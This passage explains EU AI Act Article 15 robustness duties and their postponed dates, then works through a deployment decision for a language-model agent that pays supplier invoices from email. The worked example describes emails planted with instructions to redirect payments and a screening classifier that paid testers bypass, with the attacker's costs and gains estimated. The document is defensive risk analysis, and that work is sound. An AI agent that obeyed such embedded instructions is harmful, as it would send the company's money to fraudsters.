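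The article treats accidents and attacks separately. One paragraph covers errors, faults and inconsistencies, and suggests backup or fail-safe plans. Another covers attempts to exploit weaknesses, and calls for measures "where appropriate" to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks, including inputs designed to cause a mistake. Nolte and colleagues (2025) explain in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that machine-learning researchers make a similar distinction. Work on robustness without an attacker often concerns distribution shift. Nolte and colleagues find shortcomings in the legal provisions and hope their analysis will help the people writing technical standards.

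Article 15 sets no maximum error rate, number of red-teaming hours or threat model. It directs the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods of measurement. A provider could therefore declare a very low average-case error but tell the buyer little about how the system performs under attack, although the system would still have to resist attacks.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July 2026, amended the Act and postponed them. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates:

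- 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as recruitment, credit assessment, biometrics, critical infrastructure and law enforcement.
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts.

A high-risk system put on the market before the requirements for it take effect generally falls under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, although a separate rule applies to systems intended for public authorities. An ordinary spam filter is not a high-risk system, so Article 15 would not normally cover it.

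### A worked deployment decision

Suppose a company wants a language-model agent to read suppliers' emails and pay their invoices. The company receives 100,000 emails a month, and ten of them contain instructions meant to redirect a payment. A classifier screens the emails before the agent reads them. In tests, it caught 90% of past attacks and wrongly flagged 0.1% of legitimate emails.

The company has enough staff time to handle the alarms. Staff would review about 109 emails a month, nine of them hostile. At five minutes per email, this would take about nine hours.

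Next, the company pays specialists to attack the classifier. After 40 hours, which cost $4,000, they find an email that works. A real attacker might need more time or less, so this is a rough guide. If the agent can pay up to $20,000 into any account, one success can earn the attacker five times what he spent. The company might not find out until an unpaid supplier complained a month later. By then, an attacker who redirected one $20,000 payment on each of the month's 20 working days would have taken $400,000.

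A classifier that took ten times as long to beat would cost the attacker $40,000, still a tenth of what he could steal. Limits on attempts and faster repair would narrow the gap, but the company has no good reason to think they would close it.

It therefore lets the agent pay only into accounts already on file. When a supplier wants to change its account details, an employee telephones the supplier on a number the company already holds. At 60 changes a month and ten minutes each, the calls take another ten hours a month. An email that gets past the classifier might still get a real supplier paid twice, but the company can usually recover that money. To redirect a payment, an outsider would also have to fool the employee or get around the telephone check.

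If the agent only sorted emails into folders, the classifier could reasonably be the only barrier, because a miss would do little harm and somebody could easily correct it. It should not be the only barrier when an attacker could gain more from a bypass before the operator repairs it than he would spend finding it. The same applies when the harm can't be undone, even if a bypass looks very expensive to find, because a spy or a terrorist may not care about profit and the operator may get no chance to repair the classifier after the first miss.
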